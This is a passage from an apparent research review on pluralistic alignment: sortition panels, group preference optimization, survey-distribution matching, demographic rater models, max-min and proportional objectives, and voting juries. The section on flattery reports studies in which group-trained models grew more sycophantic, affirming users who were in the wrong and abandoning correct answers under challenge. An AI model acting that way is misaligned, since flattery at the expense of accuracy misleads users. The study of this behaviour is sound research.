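Answer length is a slightly bigger worry. The longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time. The researchers call this a mild preference that does not explain the main ranking. For the Hard Panel they are surely right, since a bias of that size can't produce a 61.8% win rate. But the bias is larger than the Soft Panel's advantage, a 52.0% win rate, and could account for much of it if the Soft Panel model tended to write slightly longer answers than the full-pool model. Comparing the two models' average answer lengths would show whether it did.

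All these checks measure the judge's consistency. A consistent judge can still apply the principles differently from how the public meant them, and five rankings from the same model will share that error. Sana and colleagues list human judging among their suggestions for future work. Confirming the Hard Panel's result this way would be much easier than confirming the Soft Panel's two-point edge, which would take thousands of human judgments.

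Despite the word "pluralistic" in the later version's title, the test also provides little information about disagreement among Americans, because GPT-5.2 ranks single answers against a single list of principles. A model could score well without meeting any of the three pluralistic aims that Sorensen and colleagues set out.

### A second dataset

In the ICML version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the researchers repeated the comparison on a second preference dataset. The Hard Panel still gave the best result on PRISM, but they write in the abstract that the Soft Panel was "more competitive when hard filtering discards much higher-quality data". They now say the benefit of sortition depends on the dataset, and the abstract no longer mentions gains that grow with model size.

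The two schemes probably differ here because a Hard Panel selects people by demographics alone, so it discards careful raters as readily as careless ones. On PRISM, it kept only a tenth of the preference pairs and still did better. But when the discarded pairs are much better than the remaining ones, the model loses more from worse data than it gains from a more representative mix of people. The Soft Panel also gives some good raters less weight, but it doesn't exclude them.

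A developer with plenty of good data from a skewed rater pool would therefore have more reason to reweight the raters than to train on a single panel. Both methods can use only the preferences already collected. If the pool contains four older Black women, a lottery can put all four on the panel and reweighting can count each of them several times, but neither can supply the preferences of a fifth.

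## Training models to match one demographic group

If a rater pool contains only four older Black women, researchers can try to predict what other older Black women would say. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) tried this with survey answers in *Group Preference Optimization*. They wanted a model that gives the answers one named group would give instead of averaging everyone's, a goal that Sorensen and colleagues soon afterwards called steerable pluralism. Researchers have since trained separate models on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. These models behave differently, but it is much less clear that each group would prefer the model trained on its own feedback.

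### Predicting a group's answers from a few examples

Group Preference Optimization leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small separate network. The language model converts each survey question, together with one possible answer, into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. The small network receives a few of these embeddings, along with the share of the group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for the remaining questions.

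To train the network, the researchers need some groups whose answers they already have. At each step they pick one group at random, show the network a random portion of its answers and have it predict the rest. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^{g}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\; y_1^{g},\dots,y_m^{g}\big)\Big]$$

where $g$ is the group, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th combination of question and answer, $y_i^g$ is the share of the group that chose it, and $m$ is the number of shares the network can see, which varies from step to step. After practising on enough groups, the network can take 15 or 20 examples from a new one and make predictions without further training.

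The network is not given the group's name. When Zhao, Dang and Grover added a description of the group, the predictions got slightly worse. In one US test, the score fell from 0.946 to 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match with the group's real answers.

The tests used Pew Research Center surveys of 22 US groups, such as Hindus, Southerners and people earning under $30,000, and international surveys from 14 countries. The language models were the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. On average, the method scored 7.1% higher than the best alternative for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. One alternative, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation to train the language model to predict a group's views from examples, took about 4.7 times as long to train.

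These gains are hard to interpret because the test used new groups but not new questions. Before it was tested on Republicans, for example, the network could have been trained on how Southerners and Protestants answered the same 500 questions, and many of those people were themselves Republicans. Predicting the average of the training groups' answers for every new group might have worked well, but this method was not among the seven alternatives. The researchers give examples in which the predictions move toward the particular group, including one that reflects Hindus' concern about climate change.

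The network also never changed the language model's answers. Zhao, Dang and Grover explain that it could do so by scoring several candidate answers and keeping the best, but they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

### Matching survey answers

Later researchers mostly dropped the second network and trained language models on survey answers directly. They often measure success by the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. Mistaking "a top priority" for "an important, but not a top priority" costs less than mistaking it for "should not be done". For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the distance is

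$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \big|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\big|$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who chose one of the first $k$ answers and $F_Q(k)$ is the same share for the model. Dividing by $N-1$ puts the result between 0 and 1.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a Pew question about spending on education. About 54% of respondents called it a top priority, 34% important, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done. A model that always answered "top priority" would be an average of 0.62 steps away from the public, or 0.21 after dividing by 3. Zhao, Dang and Grover's scale subtracts this number from one, so the model would score a respectable 0.79 without representing any disagreement. Improvements in the score are therefore more informative than its absolute value.

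*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on a survey dataset 6.5 times larger than earlier ones cut the distance between models' answers and subgroups' answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best existing methods. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), training three models of seven or eight billion parameters roughly halved the distance. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also reports consistent gains across datasets and models, but warns that surveys go out of date and researchers may have to retrain models when opinions change.

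Part of the reason this works is that the training objective can aim at the shares themselves. Jo used the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q_\theta(v \mid x)$$

Here $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of people who gave answer $v$ to question $x$, and $Q_\theta(v \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose people split 60/40 and the model gives the majority's answer with probability $q$. The loss is then $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$. It is lowest where its slope, $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero, which is at $q = 0.6$. On the same split, DPO at its usual setting would push the model toward 98/2 if the reference model gave both answers equal probability.

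Jo trained the smallest Llama 3.2 chat model, with one billion parameters, on 70% of about 1,500 Pew questions. On questions not used in training, the model's average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. However, adjusting only the model's temperature, a single setting that controls how random its choices are, reduced the distance to 0.17. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from reducing the model's overconfidence, which requires no knowledge of public opinion.

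Jo also found, in a larger set of Pew surveys, that training on one topic brought the model's answers closer to the public's on other topics in almost every combination of the eight tested. The biggest gains were between related topics, such as from politics or COVID to trust in institutions. This suggests that the model learned something about how opinions on different topics are related. But Jo compared each trained model with the original model at its ordinary temperature, so some of the improvement on other topics could again have come from reducing the model's overconfidence.

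Training also had side effects that Jo could not fully explain. After the survey training, the model did worse on most topics Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model to match 100 people's answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The model's general knowledge improved, but it often stopped its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines.

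Prompting may be enough for some purposes. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the people of a country would answer a question, without training a model on any survey answers. Its method divides the country into groups using public statistics on traits such as age, religion and education. For each group, a model writes several different viewpoints and predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer. The method then averages the predictions. It came closer to the real answers than fine-tuning did on three of four models of up to 14 billion parameters.

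That comparison makes prompting look somewhat better than it is. For one of the three models, fine-tuning left it further from the public than prompting it with the country's name did (0.539 against 0.394, on a measure where lower is better), probably because the training went wrong. The best result for any model, 0.217, came from fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also found that giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, which is odd for a method meant to reproduce a population. They suggest this happened because predictions tended to be worse for the larger groups.

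A model's answers can get closer to people's on average without keeping the variety of their opinions. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the best survey-trained model had half the spread of human answers, and survey training had made an already narrow spread narrower.

### Separate models for different raters

Surveys on topics such as education or guns don't record which of two chatbot answers people would rather read. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate chatbot answers directly. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

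The study used 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers, all related to gender. The answers came from a seven-billion-parameter model without safety filtering. To get a range of views, the researchers told the model to answer as different kinds of people, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. All raters judged items from this same set, so they did not choose their own topics, unlike PRISM's participants.

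The groups rated differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if a woman had a 50% chance of giving one, a man had about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black raters than for White raters.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a rater's group only weakly predicts that rater's judgment. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 for both women and men.

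For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and trained a separate model on each group's ratings with DPO, treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. They repeated this with seven open-weight models of one billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then served as the automated judge, scoring each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1 and its emotional awareness as 0 or 1. Pooled over the seven models, the differences were:

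| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three are statistically significant. The first means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. The choice of group mattered more for emotional awareness, where training on everyone's ratings raised the score by only 0.083.

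Conservative and Black raters rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. Leniency alone should not cause this, because adding a point to every rating leaves the preference pairs unchanged. The groups probably ranked the answers differently, while GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by the same standard.

The model trained on Black raters' feedback may have been less attentive to emotion, or it may have shown attention in ways that Black raters recognise but GPT-4o-mini's scores don't reflect. Ali and colleagues describe the higher scores as improvements, but this assumes that the automated judge is right on a point where the groups seem to differ.

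A check of GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers found 85% agreement. If its errors were equally common for both models in a pair, they would make real differences look smaller. But if it misread one model's style more often than the other's, a 15% error rate could easily produce a five-point gap.

Chance differences between the groups' training data are another concern. Only 138 raters were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, covering at most 39% of the 1,761 answers. Unless the researchers matched the answers that Black and White raters saw, the two training sets contained mostly different answers. As with the single Hard Panel, agreement across models doesn't remove this problem. Splitting the raters into two groups at random and training a model on each would show how large a difference chance alone produces.

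The experiment can't show whether group feedback matters more in larger models. Ali and colleagues report that the effects were consistent across the seven models, but they did not analyse them by size. Size was also a poor guide to ability among these models. Before training, the one-billion-parameter model answered 40.5% of MMLU questions correctly, while one with seven billion parameters answered 31.5% and two of those with three billion scored no better than guessing. All seven were "uncensored" versions, so their toxicity had more room to fall than an ordinary chatbot's.

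### When raters disagree

Each answer had about three raters, and they gave different scores in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this in the toxicity data. The numbers of ratings in the table follow from the size of the dataset:

| Method | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
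| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement "carries meaningful signal", noting that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Dataset size could explain much of this difference. Requiring unanimity discards about 85% of the answers, so that model probably learned less. Using one rater at random gives the same kind of data as keeping every rating, but only a third as much, and the effect was 40% smaller.

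Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did better. A more likely reason is that a majority means little with three raters and five possible ratings. If the ratings are 1, 4 and 5, there is a three-way tie, which is broken at random. The average is 3.3, which rounds to 3 and reflects all three raters. This would also explain why majority voting was barely better than picking a single rater.

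On this reading, the methods that used the most information from the ratings did best. Another of the team's experiments fits this pattern. When they kept every rater but reduced the five-point scale to three points, the drop in toxicity shrank to 0.225, and with a yes-or-no rating it shrank to 0.198.

These results don't show that the trained model preserves minority views. Averaging the ratings removes the information about who disagreed, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. The outcome measured was also toxicity, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and a model can become less toxic without reflecting a divided group more faithfully.

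Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) addressed disagreement within a group directly in *No Preference Left Behind*. They observed that DPO tends to favour the group's dominant view, as would be expected from the 60/40 arithmetic. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, estimates how common each underlying belief is within the group, then trains the model on the preferences that go with each belief. In their tests, it matched the spread of opinion within groups better than existing methods. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when an objective combines several groups in one model.

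### Flattery as a side effect

Training a model to please one group may change more than the opinions it expresses. Ali and colleagues looked for such side effects and found none that were significant. For instance, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from one trained on men's. But they measured only two qualities. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model trained to say what one audience likes to hear might become more sycophantic in general, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. They tested this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. (The lead author is Haokai Zhao, not the Siyan Zhao of Group Preference Optimization.)

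They worked with 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, and four chat models of three to eight billion parameters. They adapted each model to each group in three ways, producing 156 versions. The simplest method added a line to the prompt stating the user's group. The second, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate replies that took the group's side. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO).

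Zhao and colleagues built the training data from Pew survey questions, without using raters. Another language model turned each question into a casual user message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every preference pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common survey answer, and the rejected reply argued for a different one. If 45% of a group chose one answer and 40% chose another, replies arguing for the second answer were always rejected. The researchers acknowledge that this discards all disagreement within the group.

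They measured fit as the share of 265 unseen questions on which the model's favoured position was also the group's most common answer. Averaged over all groups and models, it was 40% before training and 47% after DPO. Fine-tuning by imitation reached 45%, while stating the group in the prompt barely helped, at 41%. (Giving automated judges a demographic profile has similar problems: on politeness ratings, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that only 5 of 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction of the actual group.)

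The models learned preferences specific to their groups. On questions where two groups had different favourite answers, the untrained models picked a given group's favourite 29% of the time. After DPO, the model trained for that group picked it 41% of the time, while models trained for other groups picked it 28% of the time.

Every group gained, but some gained much more than others from the same number of preference pairs. These averages over the four models come from the published scores:

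| Group | Fit before | Fit after DPO | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

Even after training, the models trained to match Republicans did so only about as often as the untrained models had matched Democrats. The differences by education and income were too small to separate from noise. Chat models tend to lean left before this training, which may make it easier to move them toward Democrats' answers, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They also caution that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, since some groups may have started further from the model or been more divided. Model size made no obvious difference, and the three-billion-parameter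 Qwen model gained more than the seven-billion-parameter one.

To measure flattery, Zhao and colleagues first used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. An automated judge scored how warmly the model's reply affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's version of events, and how much it hedged. Four more measures used factual questions. Some tested whether the model changed its answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and others tested whether it abandoned a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" None of the prompts named a demographic group, so any change had to come from the earlier training.

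On three of the seven measures, the effect of DPO on sycophancy depended on the target group by more than chance would explain. Models trained for Democrats affirmed the Reddit posters more than before, and models trained for Republicans did so less, with a gap of about 0.3 points between them on a five-point scale. But the Democratic models gave up correct answers less often when challenged, on about 10% of the factual questions compared with 13% for the Republican models.

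The changes within one model often went in opposite directions, so a single sycophancy score would have hidden many of them. The changes also depended on the training method. All 52 models trained by imitation hedged less than before, by more than a full point on the five-point scale, while those trained with DPO hedged about as much as before. When users suggested wrong answers, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points for the imitation-trained models and 5.1 for the DPO models.

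Some of what looks like flattery may be a difference of opinion. In one Reddit post, a man had left work for five hours to see his 92-year-old grandmother in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. One Democratic model told him he was not the bad guy and suggested that the employer had a staffing problem. The matching Republican model pointed to workplace policy. The most similar question in both models' training data asked whether people had cut their working hours for their family, and the two groups most often gave opposite answers. The Democratic model's reply may have reflected a view of work and family that happened to favour this user. The researchers accept this explanation for the Reddit measures. It applies less to the factual questions, because they have correct answers.

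Like Ali and colleagues, they did not compare their groups with randomly formed ones, though they propose doing so in future work. They also trained each version only once, so another training run might rank some groups differently.

### Asking the groups

Both experiments show that a model's behaviour depends on which group supplied the preferences. Neither team asked members of those groups whether they liked the result. Ali and colleagues relied on GPT-4o-mini and two experts. Zhao and colleagues inferred what each group wanted from its survey answers, and only three graduate students checked the automated scoring.

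People may not want a chatbot that agrees with their group. Someone who shares the most common Republican view on immigration might still prefer an answer that sets out both sides. The training data in the sycophancy study excluded every such answer. A large minority of each group also disagrees with the view the model learned.

In a direct test, women and men would each compare the answers of a model trained on women's feedback with those of one trained on men's. If both groups preferred the same model, it would simply be the better model. If women chose the women's model more often than men did, that would be evidence of successful group alignment. About 800 independent comparisons from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 55%. Collecting that many is easily feasible, since *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic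 strata to judge 28 general-purpose models.

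## Training one model for groups that disagree

Training a separate model for each group postpones the decision about what to do when groups want different things. A developer who releases one model to everyone has to make that decision. Using representative raters isn't enough to resolve it, because the raters will have the same disagreements as the population.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with A, B or C, and two groups value the answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

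| | Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

A and B could be one-sided answers to a political question, and C a balanced one that is nobody's favourite. Averaged over everyone, A scores 0.70, C 0.67 and B 0.30, so a developer who wants the highest average picks A. If each group counts for half, C scores 0.65 and the other two 0.50. Weighting raters by their inclusion probability, as the Soft Panel does, would instead move a skewed pool toward the population's 70/30 split, which favours A. A developer who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible also picks C, since A and B each score 0 with one group. A proportional lottery picks each group's favourite with a probability equal to that group's share of the population.

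| Objective | Model's answers | Group 1 gets | Group 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Equal weight for each group | C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Proportional lottery | A 70%, B 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The lottery is the only one of the four that serves distributional pluralism, but C is as good as the lottery for group 1 and twice as good for group 2.

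Ordinary preference training picks A. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the rewards in RLHF rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, in which each person gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. Here A averages 1.4 points, C 1.0 and B 0.6. Nash learning from human feedback also picks A, because 70% of people prefer it to either alternative.

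### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the average with the minimum. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_g$ is a separate reward function for group $g$ and the other symbols are as in RLHF. They justify it by the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The rule tells a society to maximise the welfare of whoever has least.

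They also proved that a single reward function must misrepresent some groups. The lower bound on a group's error grows with how distinctive its preferences are and with the share of people outside it. Other things being equal, the bound is 1.8 times as high for a group with 10% of the population as for one with 50%.

The method doesn't require data on which group each rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats. This groups raters by preference, so the groups may not match any demographic category. They probably often won't, given how much people disagreed within each of Ali and colleagues' demographic groups. The algorithm then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the model to raise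 that reward.

In the first experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote positive reviews that were too long when trained with a single reward function. When trained with the max-min objective, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 played the raters, following instructions about the kind of answer each group liked, and it was also the automated judge. Chakraborty and colleagues tested three pairs of groups on 50 prompts each and measured win rates against the original Tulu2-7B. The averages over the three pairs are:

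| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min objective | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, groups in a 10:1 ratio | 55.0% | 45.4% |

With a 10:1 ratio, the smaller group was worse off than with no preference training. In a separate check on one pair of groups, the single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

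But the max-min model's raters came from an even mix of the two groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle row, and against that row the smaller group gained 4.3 points. With 50 prompts per pair, each of these averages has a margin of error of about eight points, so most of the benefit may have come from balancing the data. Likewise, in the running example, equal weights and the worst-off rule both pick C.

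Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the idea directly to DPO, without reward models. (Their method is unrelated to Group Preference Optimization, despite the name.) It minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the preference pairs from group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it draws a preference pair, computes the loss $\ell$ on it, and updates the weight of the group it came from:

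$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g\, e^{\,\eta\, \ell\, N/N_g}$$

Here $N_g$ is the group's number of pairs, $N$ is the total and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, then trains the model on the pair in proportion to its group's weight. Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights, and one group's loss stays 0.4 higher than the other's. With $\eta = 0.1$, ten steps move the weights to about 60/40 on average.

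Ramesh and colleagues proved that the worst group's loss approaches the lowest achievable value when the loss is convex, as it is if only the model's last layer is trained. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

A group can have a high loss because its members disagree with each other, rather than because the model fits the group poorly. If the members split 50/50 on every pair, the group's loss can't fall below 0.69, compared with 0.33 if they split 90/10. The algorithm may therefore keep adding weight to the most divided group, even though more training can't help that group.

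Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss variant on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. In each preference pair, the winner was the country's most common answer and the loser was another answer chosen at random, so the data did not capture disagreement within countries. On average over five runs, the variant produced better results for the worst-served country and smaller gaps between countries than the same training without group weights. The researchers measured how well the model ranked the two survey answers in each pair, and nobody judged its writing.

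The prompt also included the country, so the model could learn to give Japanese and Nigerian users different answers. In the running example, a model whose prompt identifies the user's group can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and everyone gets 1. The experiment mainly tested whether one small model could learn five sets of opinions equally well, since the model didn't have to compromise between them.

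### Whether small groups get a veto

The max-min objective ignores a group's size. If group 2 shrinks to 1% of the population, the average value of A rises to 0.99 and the average value of C rises to only 0.70, but the objective still picks C. Out of every 100 people, 99 lose 0.3 each so that one can gain 0.6. With many groups, the one that is hardest to please determines how the model is trained.

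"Veto" is a slight exaggeration, because the training stops favouring a group once another is worse off. If the model in the example can vary its answers, the worst-off group does best when the model gives C ten times in eleven and B once, which leaves both groups with 0.64. Group 2 can't push for more B than that, but it can still make everyone else much worse off in total.

Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective "might be overly conservative" and could reduce average performance. Their remedy is to mix the two aims:

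$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_g) \;+\; \chi\, \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_g)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ can be the groups' population shares, and $\chi$ runs from 0, for the plain average, to 1, for the worst group alone. Group size matters again when this method is applied to values instead of losses. With a 70/30 split, C scores higher than A once $\chi$ exceeds about 0.05, but when group 2 is only 1% of the population, $\chi$ has to exceed 0.33. I think this answers the objection well, but the developer still has to decide how much a small group's interests should count. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work.

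Chakraborty and colleagues reply partly on moral grounds, since the egalitarian rule is meant to protect minorities. Their experiments also suggest that this protection can do the majority little harm, since the larger group did about as well under the max-min objective as under ordinary training. However, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. The experiment would be more informative if pleasing one group meant displeasing the other, as in most political disputes.

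Both replies take the list of groups as given. Splitting a population into more groups can lower the minimum but never raise it, so whoever draws up the list or chooses the number of clusters has much influence over the result.

### Giving each group its share

A proportional objective gives each group influence in proportion to its size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to give each answer about as often as people would choose it first, using only pairwise comparisons and no information about who belongs to which group.

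The obvious method is random dictatorship, in which the model draws a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. In the example this is the 70/30 lottery. But comparisons alone aren't enough to work out how many people like each answer best. If everyone in the example always picks the answer they value more, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each by 70 to 30. The results would be the same in a population where 40% rank the answers A, C, B, 30% rank them A, B, C, and 30% rank them C, B, A. In that population, C is the favourite of 30% of people and B is nobody's favourite.

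Comparisons do set upper limits. Everyone whose favourite is A must prefer A to B and also to C, so the share of people whose favourite is A can't exceed A's result in its worst match-up. Kim and colleagues compute this limit for every answer and make the model's probabilities proportional to it:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For A, B and C the limits are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The model divides each limit by their sum, 1.3, so it gives A 54% of the time and B and C 23% each. Group 1 gets 0.70 and group 2 gets 0.37, a little more than in the pure lottery. C appears only because the comparisons are consistent with some people liking it best.

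Kim and colleagues proved that the rule satisfies four axioms. Two are standard. Monotonicity means that an answer never becomes less likely because someone ranks it higher, and Pareto efficiency means that the model favours an answer that everyone prefers to another. The other two are new:

- Under population-proportional alignment, every answer gets at least some guaranteed fraction of its first-choice share. The fraction is one divided by the sum of the limits, which is 77% here.
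- Under population-bounded manipulability, a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite only so far. For a group with share $w$, the ceiling is $(1+w)/2$ at worst, or 65% for a group of 30%.

RLHF and Nash learning violate both of the new axioms, since a bare majority can take everything.

As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the axioms use only each group's first choice. In the example, if group 2 falsely claimed to like C least, the probability of B, its first choice, would rise from 23% to 30% and C's would fall to zero. Under the manipulability axiom, this is a gain for group 2, but the value the group actually gets would drop from 0.37 to 0.30. Pareto efficiency doesn't protect C, the compromise, either. It is based on comparing single answers, and no single answer is better than another for both groups, so a lottery that is worse than C for one group and no better for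 the other still counts as efficient.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. An answer that beats every other head to head, as A does, is called a Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks this answer can't give the others their share. Kim and colleagues added a setting that moves the model gradually from proportional shares toward the Condorcet winner.

The first test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and no language model. RLHF's recommendations beat a random film 78% of the time but left out some people's favourites entirely. At its most proportional setting, the new rule beat a random film only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its share.

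The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with three billion parameters, and compared the most proportional setting with DPO. One test used simulated people's favourite colours. The other two used ordinary prompts with simulated groups that differed in the expertise or style they wanted, and GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers. "Lowest fraction" is what the worst-served group got, relative to its share:

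| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest fraction, proportional | Lowest fraction, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 61.6% | 85.7% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 50.1% | 37.9% |

The win rates are against the original Qwen model, and no people judged the answers. Only the style test shows a clear gain in proportionality with little loss in win rate. On expertise, the method barely differed from DPO, and one group still got about a seventh of its share. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications and describe the results as initial evidence.

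### Reward models as a jury

All these methods build the compromise into the model's parameters, where it is hard to inspect. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes leaving the language model unchanged and voting on its answers instead. The model generates several answers, and a jury of reward models, each imitating one real rater, ranks them. A voting rule then picks the winner.

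Training a full reward model for every rater would be expensive, so the jurors share most of their machinery. Rater $n$'s reward is a weighted sum of $K$ basis functions that are the same for everyone:

$$R_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(x,y)$$

Adding a juror requires estimating only the $K$ weights, which takes few comparisons. Freedman mainly aims to keep up with changing values. The developer would periodically recruit new raters, fit their weights and retire the longest-serving jurors.

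Freedman's demonstration was a small simulation. It used six hand-made basis functions, which correspond to moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and made-up populations for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Groups of 30 simulated jurors voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The jurors' estimated preferences ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of answers correctly. Freedman did not train a language model, and nobody judged whether the winning answers were good.

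Freedman compared four voting rules: plurality, which counts first choices; the Borda count; Copeland's method, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests; and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. When all jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury included all three centuries, they agreed on only one of the three questions.

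On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff usually selected the same answer from the mixed jury as from a purely 16th-century jury, while Borda and Copeland selected the 20th-century jury's answer. This is probably because the simulated 16th-century jurors agreed with one another far more than the others did, so more of their first choices went to the same answer. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 draws.

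Freedman prefers instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't split its support, and language models tend to write clusters of similar answers. But instant runoff would be poor at finding a compromise like C. With 21 jurors from group 1 and nine from group 2, all four rules pick A. Even with 15 from each, instant runoff eliminates C first because C is nobody's first choice, and Borda gives all three answers the same score. The jurors' reward models produce numerical scores, but the vote uses only the rankings.

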